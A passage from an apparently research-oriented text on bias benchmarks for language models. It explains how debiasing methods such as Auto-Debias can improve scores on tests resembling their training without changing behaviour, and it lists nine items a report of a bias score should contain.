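A correlation between bias scores and behaviour among untreated models may also disappear once developers train a model to improve the score. Gao and Kreiss quote Marilyn Strathern's version of this principle: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a test of 50 words can predict reading ability fairly well because pupils who know more words usually read better, but it stops doing so for a pupil who has memorised the 50 words.

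Debiasing by alignment loss comes close to this situation. Auto-Debias equalises the probabilities that a masked model gives to words after different group words, and CrowS-Pairs measures largely the same quantity on different sentences. The possible tests of an Auto-Debias model differ in how much they share with its training:

| Test | What it shares with the training |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) on the 500 training prompts | Prompts, word lists and type of prediction |
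| JSD on new prompts | Word lists and type of prediction |
| CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet | Type of prediction |
| SEAT | The network, perhaps some of the words |
| Errors in a downstream task | The network, before further training |

A better CrowS-Pairs score shows that the effect extends beyond the 500 strings, but not that the model will treat people's biographies or job applications more fairly. If improvements shrink as the tests become less like the training, the model has probably learned something specific to filling blanks. In the re-test of Auto-Debias on BERT, scores improved on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet but not on SEAT. This fits that pattern, although SEAT's instability could also be the reason.

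Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues anticipated the same problem with word embeddings. Some popular debiasing methods remove a "gender direction" from the vectors but leave stereotyped words close to the same neighbours. The researchers expected these methods to improve WEAT scores only superficially, without changing the behaviour of systems that use the embeddings. For their experiments, they chose methods that also change which words are neighbours.

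### What to report with a bias score

These findings suggest what a useful report of a bias score should contain:

1. The full prompts, the task format and the part of the answer that counts. Gan and colleagues found that choices and explanations pointed in different directions in about a third of responses, and changing the format reversed nine of 28 comparisons.
2. The average and the range over several wordings. With the same number of responses, using one template instead of 18 conditions raised the error from 1.85 points to 10.63.
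3. The results of identical repeated calls, if the model generates its answers. Without the 6.3% of answers that changed on repetition, the 10.5% that changed with the wording would look like a pure wording effect.
4. A neutral control, such as "person" in place of the occupation. More than half of the gap that Alnegheimish and colleagues measured with templates remained in this control.
5. The word lists, with a confidence interval that reflects the choice of words. Selvam and colleagues changed the ranking of models merely by drawing different samples of occupations.
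6. The components of any combined score. In BanglaBBQ, a model can lower its score by answering "unknown" more often, even if its remaining answers are as stereotyped as before.
7. For a comparison of models, results from the same prompts and the same software, and the number of pairs that change order. The switch to another online service makes Qwen3-8B's change of rank hard to interpret.
8. A test on the intended task, with prompts that do not announce a test of bias. Lum and colleagues found that short tests did not predict bias in stories and exercises, and Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender changes the pronouns a model prefers.
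9. For a debiased model, the overlap between its training and each test, and at least one result from a test that does not rely on the predictions the training equalised. Otherwise a better score may only confirm that the training loss went down.
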